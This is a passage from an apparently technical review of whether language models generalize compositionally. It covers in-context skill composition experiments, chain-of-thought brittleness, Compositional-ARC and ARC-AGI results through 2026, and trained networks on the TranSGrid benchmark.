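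It's unclear whether quiet quitting explains CoT's 19.0% on P3. A model that stops checking relations would end up near its zero-shot score, but code-davinci-002 had three worked solutions to imitate, which probably kept it writing steps, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how long its answers were. All eight models in RELIC now have successors, and the results don't show whether these also cut their reasoning short.

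### Which explanation covers which failure

Accumulating errors fit PoT's slow decline with random letters and some of the mistakes in RELIC. They also fit failures on long routine tasks like the running total, but models can now handle much longer tasks of this kind. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, which is roughly one error in ten thousand steps if the errors are independent. A grid-world command needs a few dozen comparisons at most.

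Explaining CoT's drop from P1 to P3 requires a weak relation step, probably combined with guessing. Errors in matching colour and shape, of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe, can explain only a small part of the drop.

PoT's collapse on C2 is the only failure that a misread sentence explains but accumulating errors don't. It needs a different remedy, because more reliable steps, or an interpreter to carry them out, would help with relations but not when the model has attached a clause to the wrong noun.

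## Do models match the query to a familiar example instead of combining the parts?

If code-davinci-002 misread nested commands the same way each time, it may have treated each one as two clauses joined by "and", the closest pattern in its prompt. More generally, a model given a new combination may follow the most similar example instead of combining the parts.

Later experiments on other models support this matching explanation for tasks where one skill is applied to the output of another. The support is much weaker when the skills apply to separate parts of the input. Code-davinci-002 itself handled some new combinations almost perfectly when the examples in its prompt were well chosen.

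### A query with three plausible answers

The most direct test comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* They showed models examples of two simple skills and then asked a question that needed both. In one of their nine tasks, an asterisk in front of two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". The prompt shows examples but never states the rules:

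```
* Dry Lie         ->  Wet Stand
Sad Less #        ->  Less Sad
* Eager Proud #   ->  Humble Listless
* Rich Humble #   ->  ?
```

The correct answer is "Proud Poor". A model that matches the question to the asterisk example will answer "Poor Proud", and one that matches it to the hash example will answer "Humble Rich", so each wrong answer shows which skill the model left out.

The models can already give a word's opposite and swap two words on request. But they can't have learned in pretraining that an asterisk means "opposite", so they have to infer what the symbols mean from the prompt. The nine tasks come from *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024) and pair skills such as capitalizing a word, putting a verb in the past tense and adding one to a number.

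Liu and colleagues tested twelve open models. Seven Llama models from Meta's first two generations and two Mistral models date from 2023. The other three are Llama 3.3 70B and two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Each prompt contained 2 to 30 examples of each simple skill and up to 10 examples of the combination, in random order. The researchers averaged the scores over four orders.

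### More examples of the parts, lower scores

More examples of each skill usually lowered accuracy on the combined task, even though they should make it easier to work out what the symbols mean. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on average as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. More examples of the combination raised accuracy on the combined task but lowered it on questions that needed only one skill. Each kind of example seems to have interfered with questions of the other kind.

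The accuracy of Llama-2-70B and Mistral's 8x7B model barely dropped on tasks they could already do well, but it fell substantially on harder ones such as opposition and swap.

Liu and colleagues then looked at the wrong answers on opposition and swap. They kept 10 swap examples and 5 combined examples in the prompt and added more and more opposition examples. The share of answers that only replaced the words with their opposites went up, while the shares that only swapped them or did both went down. They conclude that a model may match the question to examples of any task, with probability proportional to the number of examples of that task.

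That conclusion can't be exactly right, judging by the paper's own results. With 30 examples of each of the two skills and 2 of the combination, a model that matched the question to examples in proportion to their number would treat it as a combination only 2 times in 62, or about 3%. The weakest of the twelve models scored 32.6% on such prompts, averaged over the nine tasks, and the strongest 80.8%. So the combined examples affect the answers far more than their number would predict, probably because they contain both of the symbols in the question.

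Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, found independent evidence that models weigh several tasks at once. They mixed examples of three or four tasks in one prompt, with 20 examples of each. One set asked for a country's capital, its continent or its name in capital letters. GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave noticeable probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks. Xiong and colleagues describe this with a formula that they call an oversimplification:

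```
P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ_t  P(output | task t, prompt) · P(task t | prompt)
```

The sum runs over the tasks t that the model could infer from the prompt. In a small GPT-2 network trained from scratch, the weights closely followed the mix of examples, so when a prompt had equal numbers of examples of two tasks, each task's answer had a probability of about one half. The large models favoured some tasks over others. Llama-3 70B, for instance, gave more weight to sums in digits than to sums in words, even though the prompt contained equal numbers of each.

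The formula also suggests that combinations are difficult because a new one gets probability only if the model represents it as a separate task. If the model assigns probability only to "opposites" and "swap", more examples of either will only shift probability between two wrong answers.

### Which parts of an example the models use

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues changed one part of the combined examples at a time. When they replaced the asterisk and hash with a pair of parentheses, in both the combined examples and the question, adding simple examples made little difference because they no longer shared a symbol with the question. When they kept the symbols but changed the words, so that the combined examples showed capitalization, adding simple examples still affected accuracy. The models seem to match examples to the question mainly by their symbols, but the words also had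 some influence, since changing them altered the trend in some models.

The researchers also compared the outputs of Mistral-7B's attention layers on 100 simple and 100 combined questions, all asked after the same set of examples. On opposition and swap, a simple and a combined question produced outputs about as similar as two questions of the same kind. On opposition and past tense, which the model solves well, the outputs for simple and combined questions were clearly different. This fits the idea that the model fails when it doesn't distinguish combined questions from simple ones. But the comparison covers only two tasks in one small model, and it can't show that the similar outputs caused the errors.

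Opposition and swap is also hard because many words have more than one opposite, a difficulty unrelated to combining skills. The nine models that Xu and colleagues tested got only 51% to 68% right when the whole task was finding opposites. Some of the errors on the combined task are probably unexpected opposites.

### Why worked steps were not enough

Liu and colleagues tried chain-of-thought (CoT) demonstrations, which should help the models notice the combination because they show one skill at a time. The team rewrote each combined example to include the intermediate result, as in "* Rich Humble # -> Poor Proud # -> Proud Poor", but adding simple examples still lowered accuracy. The models copied the two-step layout but sometimes applied the wrong skill within a step. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" and then answered "Respect Grow". It should only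 have swapped the words in the last step, but it also turned them back into their opposites.

Liu and colleagues give a mathematical account of what is missing. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step uses one skill from a set H. A learner that sees k_c examples of the finished combination, and ignores its structure, can keep its error below

```
error ≤ (T · ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / k_c
```

with probability 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. A learner that sees the intermediate results, and knows which step each simple example belongs to, can identify every skill if it has

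```
k ≥ (ln|H| + ln(T/δ)) / ε₀
```

examples for each step. Here any two skills in H must give different results on more than a share ε₀ of the inputs.

With eight possible skills and δ, ε₀ and the allowed error all set to 10%, a learner that ignores the structure needs roughly 65 examples for a two-step task and 231 for a ten-step task. A learner that knows the steps needs roughly 51 examples per step for the two-step task and 67 per step for the ten-step task, and it can reuse the simple examples for other combinations. Liu and colleagues also prove that a learner that can't tell which examples belong to which task will make substantial errors on some combinations. These results describe ideal learners, so they show what information is useful but don't predict how a particular language model will behave.

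### Expanded chain of thought

The theory led Liu and colleagues to a new prompt format, Expanded Chain-of-Thought (ExpCoT). It treats each simple example as a combined example with some steps missing, and marks the gaps with question marks:

```
Step1: * Rich Humble #   Step2: Poor Proud #   Step3: Proud Poor
Step1: * Dry Lie         Step2: Wet Stand      Step3: ???
Step1: ???               Step2: Sad Less #     Step3: Less Sad
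```

In the layout, finding opposites leads from step 1 to step 2, and swapping leads from step 2 to step 3. The table gives per cent accuracy over the nine tasks, with 30 examples of each skill and 2 of the combination.

| Model | Answers only | CoT | ExpCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 13B | 56.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 30B | 67.6 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Llama 65B | 63.4 | 64.0 | 75.7 |
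| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.7 | 65.7 | 70.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 70B | 71.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 |
| **Average** | 63.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 |

ExpCoT gave the best score for ten of the twelve models. Simply labelling each example as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite" raised accuracy by about three points on average across the nine models from 2023, but extra simple examples still lowered accuracy. So identifying the task each example comes from helps, but the models also needed information about where the skill belongs in the sequence.

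By contrast, ordinary CoT already raised the scores of the two 70B models from the newer group by about 15 points, and ExpCoT made little further difference. Difficulty fitting skills to steps may therefore mainly affect older and smaller models.

ExpCoT also needs someone to work out the order of the steps beforehand, which is the part that was hard for the models. This makes it more useful for diagnosing the failure than for fixing it.

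### Separate parts or a sequence

Xu and colleagues found earlier that the kind of combination matters. Some of their tasks apply each skill to a different part of the input. For example, a model should turn "684 cat" into "685 CAT" by adding one to the number and capitalizing the word. Other tasks apply one skill to the output of another. For example, a model should turn "( * bell * ford )" into "FORD BELL" by capitalizing both words and swapping them.

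Each prompt contained ten examples. The table shows Llama 2's accuracy in per cent when the examples covered only the separate skills. The last column gives the 70B model's score when the examples showed the combination itself.

| Combination | Type | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize, add one | separate parts | 74 | 69 | 97 | 100 |
| Capitalize, swap | sequence | 7 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
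| Capitalize, sum two numbers | sequence | 3 | 23 | 44 | 100 |
| Past tense, swap | sequence | 0 | 1 | 62 | 98 |
| Opposite, swap | sequence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |

When the examples showed the combination, the 70B model solved almost everything except opposites. So it could carry out these sequences, but often couldn't work them out from examples of the separate skills.

Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on separate parts but generally not on sequences. The Llama 2 scores only partly support this, because the 70B model did much better than the 7B model on three of the four sequences. In the first Llama generation, however, the 65B model scored 13% on capitalize and swap, below the 13B model's 30%. Llama 3 scored 52% at 8B and 72% at 70B.

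GPT-4 and Claude 3 also failed the one capitalize-and-swap question that Xu and colleagues show. Xu and colleagues say that written instructions helped Claude 3 and ChatGPT, but they did not measure by how much.

To explain the difference, Xu and colleagues analyse a one-layer network with simplified attention. The network can learn both skills from the same prompt without confusing them if each skill depends on its own input features and the examples of that skill vary almost entirely along those features. If the features overlap, examples of one skill may not help with the other.

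The grid-world splits involve a similar distinction. To find a green circle, a model can check colour and shape independently. To follow a nested clause, it has to work in sequence, finding the right blue cylinder before looking for a red square in the same row. Code-davinci-002 with program-of-thought (PoT) prompting fits this pattern, scoring very high on yellow squares (A1) and very low on nested clauses (C2). The parallel is loose, though, because Xu and colleagues tested word puzzles, not grids.

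### Better examples for code-davinci-002

An earlier study, *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023), tested the same model as Zhang and colleagues. They adapted COGS, the benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. The ten examples they chose for each test sentence had to contain all of its words but could not contain the combination being tested.

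In one set of prompts, they chose examples at random within those rules. In another, they preferred examples whose grammatical structure overlapped with the test sentence's. The table compares the accuracy of code-davinci-002 with that of GPT2-Large, a 0.7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on the whole training set.

| What is new in the test sentence | Words covered | Similar structure too | Fine-tuned GPT2-Large |
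|---|---|---|---|
| A known noun in a new role | 92.2 | 99.8 | 93.6 |
| A known verb in a new sentence pattern | 77.1 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| A phrase such as "in a room" attached to the subject | 60.8 | 65.3 | 14.0 |
| A longer chain of "that" clauses | 62.1 | 87.0 | 5.4 |
| Deeper nesting of phrases | 12.3 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | 60.9 | 75.6 | 42.2 |

Changing only the examples raised the average by almost 15 points. Prompting also beat the fine-tuned model by a wide margin, the reverse of the result on ReaSCAN. But GPT2-Large is a general-purpose model, and nobody adapted its design to the task the way Sikarwar and colleagues did with GroCoT.

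These results partly fit the matching explanation, since accuracy rose when the examples looked more like the test. But copying alone can't explain a score of 99.8% on nouns in new roles. In one such case, the prompt contains "shark" only as a single word, along with sentences about other subjects, and the model has to translate a sentence in which a shark draws a boy. Doing this correctly requires putting a known word into a known pattern, which is a simple form of composition.

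The errors on nested phrases also differ from those on C2. An and colleagues report that the overall structure of the model's answers was close to correct, but the model often put in the wrong words. Their pool of examples included some nesting, though much shallower than in the test. Zhang and colleagues' pool had none, which may be why most of the programs for C2 seem to have had the wrong structure.

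Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022) point out in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* that when a test needs a structure that the training data lack, no single example may be similar enough. Instead of choosing examples by similarity alone, they chose a varied set that together covered all the needed structures, and accuracy improved substantially on three datasets. A recent model with a different design seems to have the same problem. In *BDH-CQ* (2026), a model that reasons through repeated internal steps solved none of 24 ordering problems of length 8 when all its examples were shorter.

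Changing the order of the examples changed average accuracy by at most 1.5 points in An and colleagues' study, but Liu and colleagues saw drastic differences on opposition and swap with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. One possible reason is that An and colleagues chose every example to suit the test sentence, so there were few misleading ones for the model to match.

Even with good examples, the models depended on familiar words. When An and colleagues replaced the words in the output formulas with random letters, accuracy dropped sharply and the models made more mistakes in the structure of the formulas. PoT also did worse when Zhang and colleagues used random letters on the grid.

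### Copying a familiar line of reasoning

Matching can also happen within the reasoning steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to transform short strings of letters and write out each step. One operation shifts every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

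In one experiment, a model learned only to replace the letters of a string and then move the first letter to the end. The researchers then asked it to replace the letters of HUSP twice, which should give UHFC and then HUSP again. The model wrote UHFC but then moved the first letter to the end, as in training, and answered HFCU.

Two operations can be paired in four ways. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of these pairs and tested it on the fourth, its intermediate steps were always right, but only 0.01% of its final answers were. When the model had learned the two operations in one order and was tested on the other, every intermediate step was wrong, but every final answer was correct because the order doesn't affect the result. When the researchers added a third operation for which order does matter, the models got nothing right on reversed pairs.

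Model size hardly mattered between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Larger pretrained models also failed after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. On the new pair, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%, although both scored 100% on the pairs they had learned. Adding a small amount of the missing pair to the training data, about 0.015%, generally fixed the problem.

Zhao and colleagues describe chain-of-thought reasoning as a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and support this with a bound on the test error:

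```
test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + sampling term
```

B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 for identical data to 1 for no overlap. For a pair that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a model will fail on a new pair, and the evidence for a mirage comes from the experiments.

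Those experiments gave the models little reason to learn the operations separately, because they could do perfectly in training by learning three fixed procedures. More varied training might have led to a different result. The experiments also tested what models learn when their weights change, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested what models pick up from a prompt, so the parallel with code-davinci-002 is indirect.

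There is also evidence that language models don't always take such shortcuts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examines questions that take two steps of recall, such as the birth year of a book's author. The models sometimes worked through the intermediate answer and sometimes went straight to the final one. They tended to skip the intermediate answer when a simple shift in the model's internal representation led from the question to the final answer.

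### Does matching explain the grid-world scores?

Matching fits the C2 result well. Code-davinci-002 did worse there when it wrote programs than when it had no examples, so the worked examples may have misled it. Experiments by Liu and colleagues show that examples can mislead models, at least older open models solving word puzzles. They didn't test frontier models such as GPT-5, but some newer reasoning models still apply one transformation where a task calls for three.

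Matching explains much less of the loss on ordinary relative clauses. Accuracy fell about as steeply with no demonstrations as with five, so the demonstrations neither caused the drop nor prevented it. Code-davinci-002 may still have relied on patterns from its training data. One way to test for matching would be to count the wrong answers in which the chosen object satisfied exactly one of the two clauses, as Liu and colleagues counted the answers that applied only one skill. Zhang and colleagues haven't published the answers needed for this count.

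## Do larger and reasoning models close the gap?

Many of code-davinci-002's successors are larger or trained to reason at length before answering. In tests from 2022, prompted models improved with size but usually did worse than small models trained on the task. In a later grid test, a reasoning model did far better than other models of the time when its prompt demonstrated the combination, but solved fewer than 1% of cases when the prompt showed only the parts. The best models of 2026 solve nearly every puzzle on the standard grid leaderboard, but nobody seems to have published their scores on a grid test that shows the parts and asks for the combination.

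### Larger models in 2022

In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) measured how model size affects semantic parsing, which means translating sentences into a formal language such as database queries. They compared prompted versions of Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, with fine-tuned models, including versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. PaLM's accuracy rose consistently with size, but on most train-test splits it still scored below a much smaller fine-tuned model.

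As the fine-tuned models got larger, their scores stayed flat or fell on every dataset but one. Given a request to schedule a meeting "with my team", the smallest T5 correctly wrote a command that looks up the user's team, but the 11-billion-parameter T5 wrote a command for an event titled "Team Meeting". The larger model had seen many calendar commands in training but few that also used the staff directory, and it treated the new phrase as part of an ordinary calendar command. The researchers didn't see this tendency grow with size in the prompted models.

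Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, looked at how much a prompted model loses when the combination is new. They took the demonstrations either from the same split as the question or from the other one, and compared the average accuracies:

```
relative gap = (familiar − unfamiliar) / familiar
```

A model that gets 80% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones right has a relative gap of 25%. On GeoQuery, a set of questions paired with database queries, larger models had smaller relative gaps in all four model families tested.

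A model can have a small relative gap and still score poorly. On SCAN, the larger of two Codex models got about 16% of the unfamiliar cases right and the smaller one about 2%, yet their relative gaps were similar. Every model outside the Codex family scored almost zero on SCAN and on CFQ, another question-to-query dataset. The Codex models were the largest in the study and were also trained on code, so their lead can't be attributed to size alone.

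### Three rules at once

*Compositional–ARC*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a harder test of later models. It uses 10-by-10 grids, each containing one or two coloured objects. An object can move one cell right or down, rotate 90 degrees, flip, grow by one cell leftward or upward, or become red or orange.

Each test case, or episode, has its own three rules: one for objects of a certain shape, one for objects of a certain colour, and one for any object that shares its grid with a particular second object, the neighbour. In one episode, the shape might make an object turn clockwise, the colour might make it move right, and the neighbour might make it grow leftward.

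The model sees 12 solved examples. Six show a single rule (two per rule), and six show two rules acting together (two per pair). The query is an object to which all three rules apply. Because the rules are arbitrary and differ between episodes, a model can't have learned them in pretraining, as it could have learned the phrase "red square". In the control condition, the model instead sees three examples in which the same three rules act together.

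The researchers tested each model on one query from each of 8,546 episodes. The table gives exact match in per cent.

| Model | Three examples of the full combination | Twelve examples of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, with images | 19.42 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 2.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with images | 17.19 | 2.05 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04 | 0.53 |
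| Llama 3B, trained on ARC puzzles | 85.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3B, after test-time training | not tested | 73.70 |
| Mistral 8B, trained on ARC puzzles | 95.71 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 8B, after test-time training | not tested | 78.20 |

The results for o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, are the most informative. When it saw the full combination, it was more than twice as accurate as GPT-4o and Gemini, so it could often work out and apply three changes at once. When it saw only the parts, it solved about 45 of the 8,546 episodes. The most accurate model with direct examples therefore lost the largest share of its accuracy without them. By Hosseini and colleagues' formula, its relative gap is 99%, compared with 96% for GPT-4o and 91% for Gemini. The conditions also differ in the number of examples, so this isn't quite the same measurement as theirs.

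The prompt explicitly required the models to combine rules. It stated that the first six examples showed single transformations, that the last six applied several at once, and that the models would need to combine these further for the final grid.

In other ways the set-up was unfavourable to the general-purpose models. The researchers set o3-mini to low effort to save money, which limits how long it reasons. They also told every model to return only the final grid. Although o3-mini could still use hidden reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini had to write out 100 cells with no intermediate steps. They might have done better if they could reason in writing, though Zheng and colleagues found that written reasoning often hurts when a model has to infer a rule from examples. The scores are therefore a fair measure of direct answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, and of o3-mini at low effort.

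### Do the examples settle the answer?

A score near zero would mean little if the study examples didn't determine the right answer. They might not, because the result of several transformations can depend on their order, and the paper doesn't state which order its generator uses.

The published statistics imply that about half the test set combines moving, flipping and growing, and the other half combines moving, turning and growing. In the first combination, the order can matter only when the object touches the edge of the grid or the neighbour gets in the way. Otherwise, moving an object doesn't change its shape, growing adds a copy of it shifted by one cell, and flipping it before or after growing gives the same cells.

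Turning and growing do interfere with each other. Take a bar of two cells, with one rule that turns it clockwise around its top-left cell and another that makes it grow upward:

```
start        turn, then grow     grow, then turn
. . . .      . X . .             X X . .
. X X .      . X . .             X X . .
. . . .      . X . .             . . . .
```

Turning first gives a column of three cells, and growing first gives a square of four. Single-rule examples alone would not show which order is correct, but the prompt also contains two examples that combine only these two rules, and these show which order the generator used. The third rule moves the object by one cell without changing its shape. The study examples therefore determine the answer, as long as the generator uses the same order for two rules and for three.

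A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained on many such episodes with changing rules, solved 78.26% of the test cases from the same 12 examples. The examples must therefore contain enough information to solve at least that share of the cases, apart from a few lucky guesses.

### What the wrong answers look like

The researchers sorted the wrong answers by comparing them with the objects that would result from applying only some of the rules. The table shows the percentage of each model's errors in each category.

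| Model | No change | One rule | Two rules | Right shape, wrong place | Wrong shape | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 79.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6 | 11.4 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 58.3 | 0.6 |
| o3-mini | 5.1 | 30.9 | 13.1 | 0.8 | 49.3 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.5 | 53.4 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 8B, after test-time training | 2.5 | 5.1 | 71.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

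GPT-4o mostly produced shapes that match neither a single rule nor a pair of rules. It may have made mistakes in applying the rules, since it also got the shape wrong in 43% of cases when it saw the full combination. It may also have applied all three rules in the wrong order, which would usually give a wrong shape, but order matters in only about half of the episodes, so this can't account for most of its errors.

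The models that were better at carrying out transformations made errors that are easier to interpret. In 44% of o3-mini's errors and 82% of Mistral 8B's, the model applied one or two of the three rules correctly and left out the rest. The matching explanation predicts this pattern. Mistral's training may have encouraged matching, because every example in an ordinary ARC puzzle shows the same rule.

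When o3-mini applied only some of the rules, it left out the neighbour rule 93% of the time, and Gemini did so 74% of the time. (These percentages come from adding up the paper's counts for each rule and pair.) A model that dropped rules at random would leave out the neighbour rule about half the time. The neighbour rule is the only one that depends on another object, so this resembles code-davinci-002's trouble with relative clauses. But in the rule sets that the paper describes, the neighbour rule is also the one that makes objects grow. If that holds throughout the test set, the models may have had trouble making objects grow rather than noticing the second object.

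All models got the colours right in at least 97% of cases, but this is weak evidence of their abilities because neither tested combination includes a colour change. A model only had to keep the object's original colour.

### Updating the weights on the same examples

The team that won the 2024 ARC Prize, a competition on grid puzzles, had already fine-tuned the Llama and Mistral models in the table on large collections of such puzzles. Without further training, the models did very well on direct examples but as badly as GPT-4o on the parts.

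Test-time training raised Mistral 8B's score from 0.70% to 78.20% and Llama 3B's from 0.87% to 73.70%. The researchers temporarily updated the models' weights using only the study examples that come with the test cases, and never the queries' answers or any example with three rules at once. They went through the examples 48 times with variations, such as rotated grids, swapped colours and a different order of examples. To keep the updates small, they trained added low-rank matrices (LoRA) rather than all of the models' weights. The models then answered the queries as before, by generating several candidate grids and choosing among them.

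The prompt already contained these examples, so missing information can't explain the low score before the update. Mistral could also carry out three changes at once, as it scored 95.71% when shown the full combination. But it couldn't work out the combination from the single rules and pairs in its prompt, and brief training on the same examples largely fixed this.

How much this result reveals about how models read a prompt depends on whether the researchers started again from the original weights for each episode. The paper describes updating on "the study examples of the test data" but doesn't specify this. If they did start again, the model learned from only the 12 examples in each episode. If they updated one model on all the episodes together, it learned from more than 100,000 examples of single rules and pairs, and could have picked up how this family of puzzles works in general, which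 no single prompt could teach it. The result would then be closer to ordinary training on a new task, although the model still had to generalize to combinations of three.

In 72% of its remaining errors after the update, Mistral applied exactly two of the three rules. These errors made up about 16% of all test cases and suggest that the model sometimes learned to copy the pairs rather than to combine rules freely. The neighbour rule no longer caused special trouble, as only 16% of the partial answers left it out.

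Nobody has run the same experiment on GPT-4o, Gemini or o3-mini, so it doesn't show that their failures have the same cause. But it does rule out insufficient examples as an explanation for those failures.

### Grid puzzles in 2026

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on Compositional-ARC, ReaSCAN, gSCAN or GSRR, so it's unknown whether they would still fail these tests. The data and code for Compositional-ARC are public, so running it on newer models would be straightforward.

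Official results on related puzzles show very fast progress. They come from ARC Prize, which maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks and tests new models as they come out. In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it has to explore an interactive environment and work out both the rules and the goal. The table gives selected scores in per cent.

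| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 17 October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August | 87.5 | 42.4 | not listed |
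| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |

Among the reasoning models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6%, according to an earlier list from ARC Prize. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, and lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" among their common failures. Within months, GPT-6 had almost solved ARC-AGI-3.

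Some of that gain depends on the harness, the program around the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with one that also preserves its reasoning between requests, despite running at a lower effort setting.

The ARC-AGI-2 results are relevant to composition because many of its puzzles need several steps. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these benchmarks, combining several steps or rules is the most challenging of the skills that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 test. But the examples in an ARC puzzle show the complete rule, as in the control condition of Compositional-ARC. A model that scores 95% has therefore shown that it can work out a complicated rule from examples of that rule, but not that it can combine rules it saw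 separately. Mistral 8B was better at the first than the second, but it is a small model trained specifically on ARC puzzles, so its gap is no basis for predicting how GPT-6.2 would do.

### Does a model that solves one case know the rule?

A high ARC score also doesn't show how reliably a model applies the rule it has inferred, because each puzzle has only a few test grids. With scores on ARC-AGI-1 near the maximum, *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related cases.

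In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-weight models. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and ran every language model in its reasoning mode. The table gives the average accuracy over all test grids.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.89 |
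| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.04 |

Size clearly helped within each family. Model generation mattered more, since Qwen3.5-27B scored six times as high as Qwen3-32B, which is slightly larger and also reasons before it answers. Neither size nor a reasoning mode is enough by itself, and the improvement must come largely from how developers trained the newer model.

Even the best model was inconsistent. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and for 69% of the puzzles at least one model solved all ten grids, so unclear puzzles don't explain the inconsistency. Qwen3.5-27B often seems to have inferred a rule that was only partly right, or applied the right one unreliably. It did best on puzzles about position, such as finding the centre (83%), and worst on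 those that require counting (33%) or judging whether objects are the same (36%).

The study also repeats the comparison between prompted and trained models. VARC, a network with 18 million parameters trained from scratch on the three examples of each puzzle, got 17.59% of the test grids right, better than Qwen3-32B but far below Qwen3.5-27B. With 24 examples of each puzzle, VARC got 77.4% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids in 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models. The language models had only three examples of each puzzle, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one on ReaSCAN. With equal numbers of examples, the best prompted models did much better than VARC.

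These puzzles don't include held-out combinations, and Mondorf and colleagues deliberately left out closed models such as GPT-6.2. The results show that some models from 2026 still apply rules inconsistently, but they don't show whether the leading models do.

### Trained networks on interacting moves

TranSGrid, a grid benchmark introduced in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, September 2026), tests unfamiliar combinations more directly, but only on trained networks. The model is given two 6 by 6 boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns one into the other. A move can shift a row or column, swap two neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a block of four cells. Any series that produces the target board counts as correct.

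Moves on overlapping cells can partly cancel out. Rotating one block, then an overlapping block, and then the first block back leaves only four cells changed, so it is hard to tell from the boards that there were three moves. TranSGrid contains many such cases, while an ordinary test set consists of new boards with random moves.

Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million examples each. The table shows the share of cases that three of them solved.

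| Parameters (millions) | Ordinary test set | TranSGrid | Hardest third of TranSGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25.81 | 16.10 | 0.25 |
| 11.13 | 71.27 | 32.06 | 5.38 |
| 88.43 | 79.63 | 55.31 | 15.75 |

Larger networks did better on everything, but the relative gap between the ordinary cases and TranSGrid didn't shrink steadily with size. It was 38% for the smallest network, 55% for the middle one and 31% for the largest. When the researchers rearranged the moves to act on separate parts of the board, the largest network's score rose to 78.42%, about the same as on the ordinary test set. The series of moves was still the same length, so the difficulty came from how the moves affected one another.

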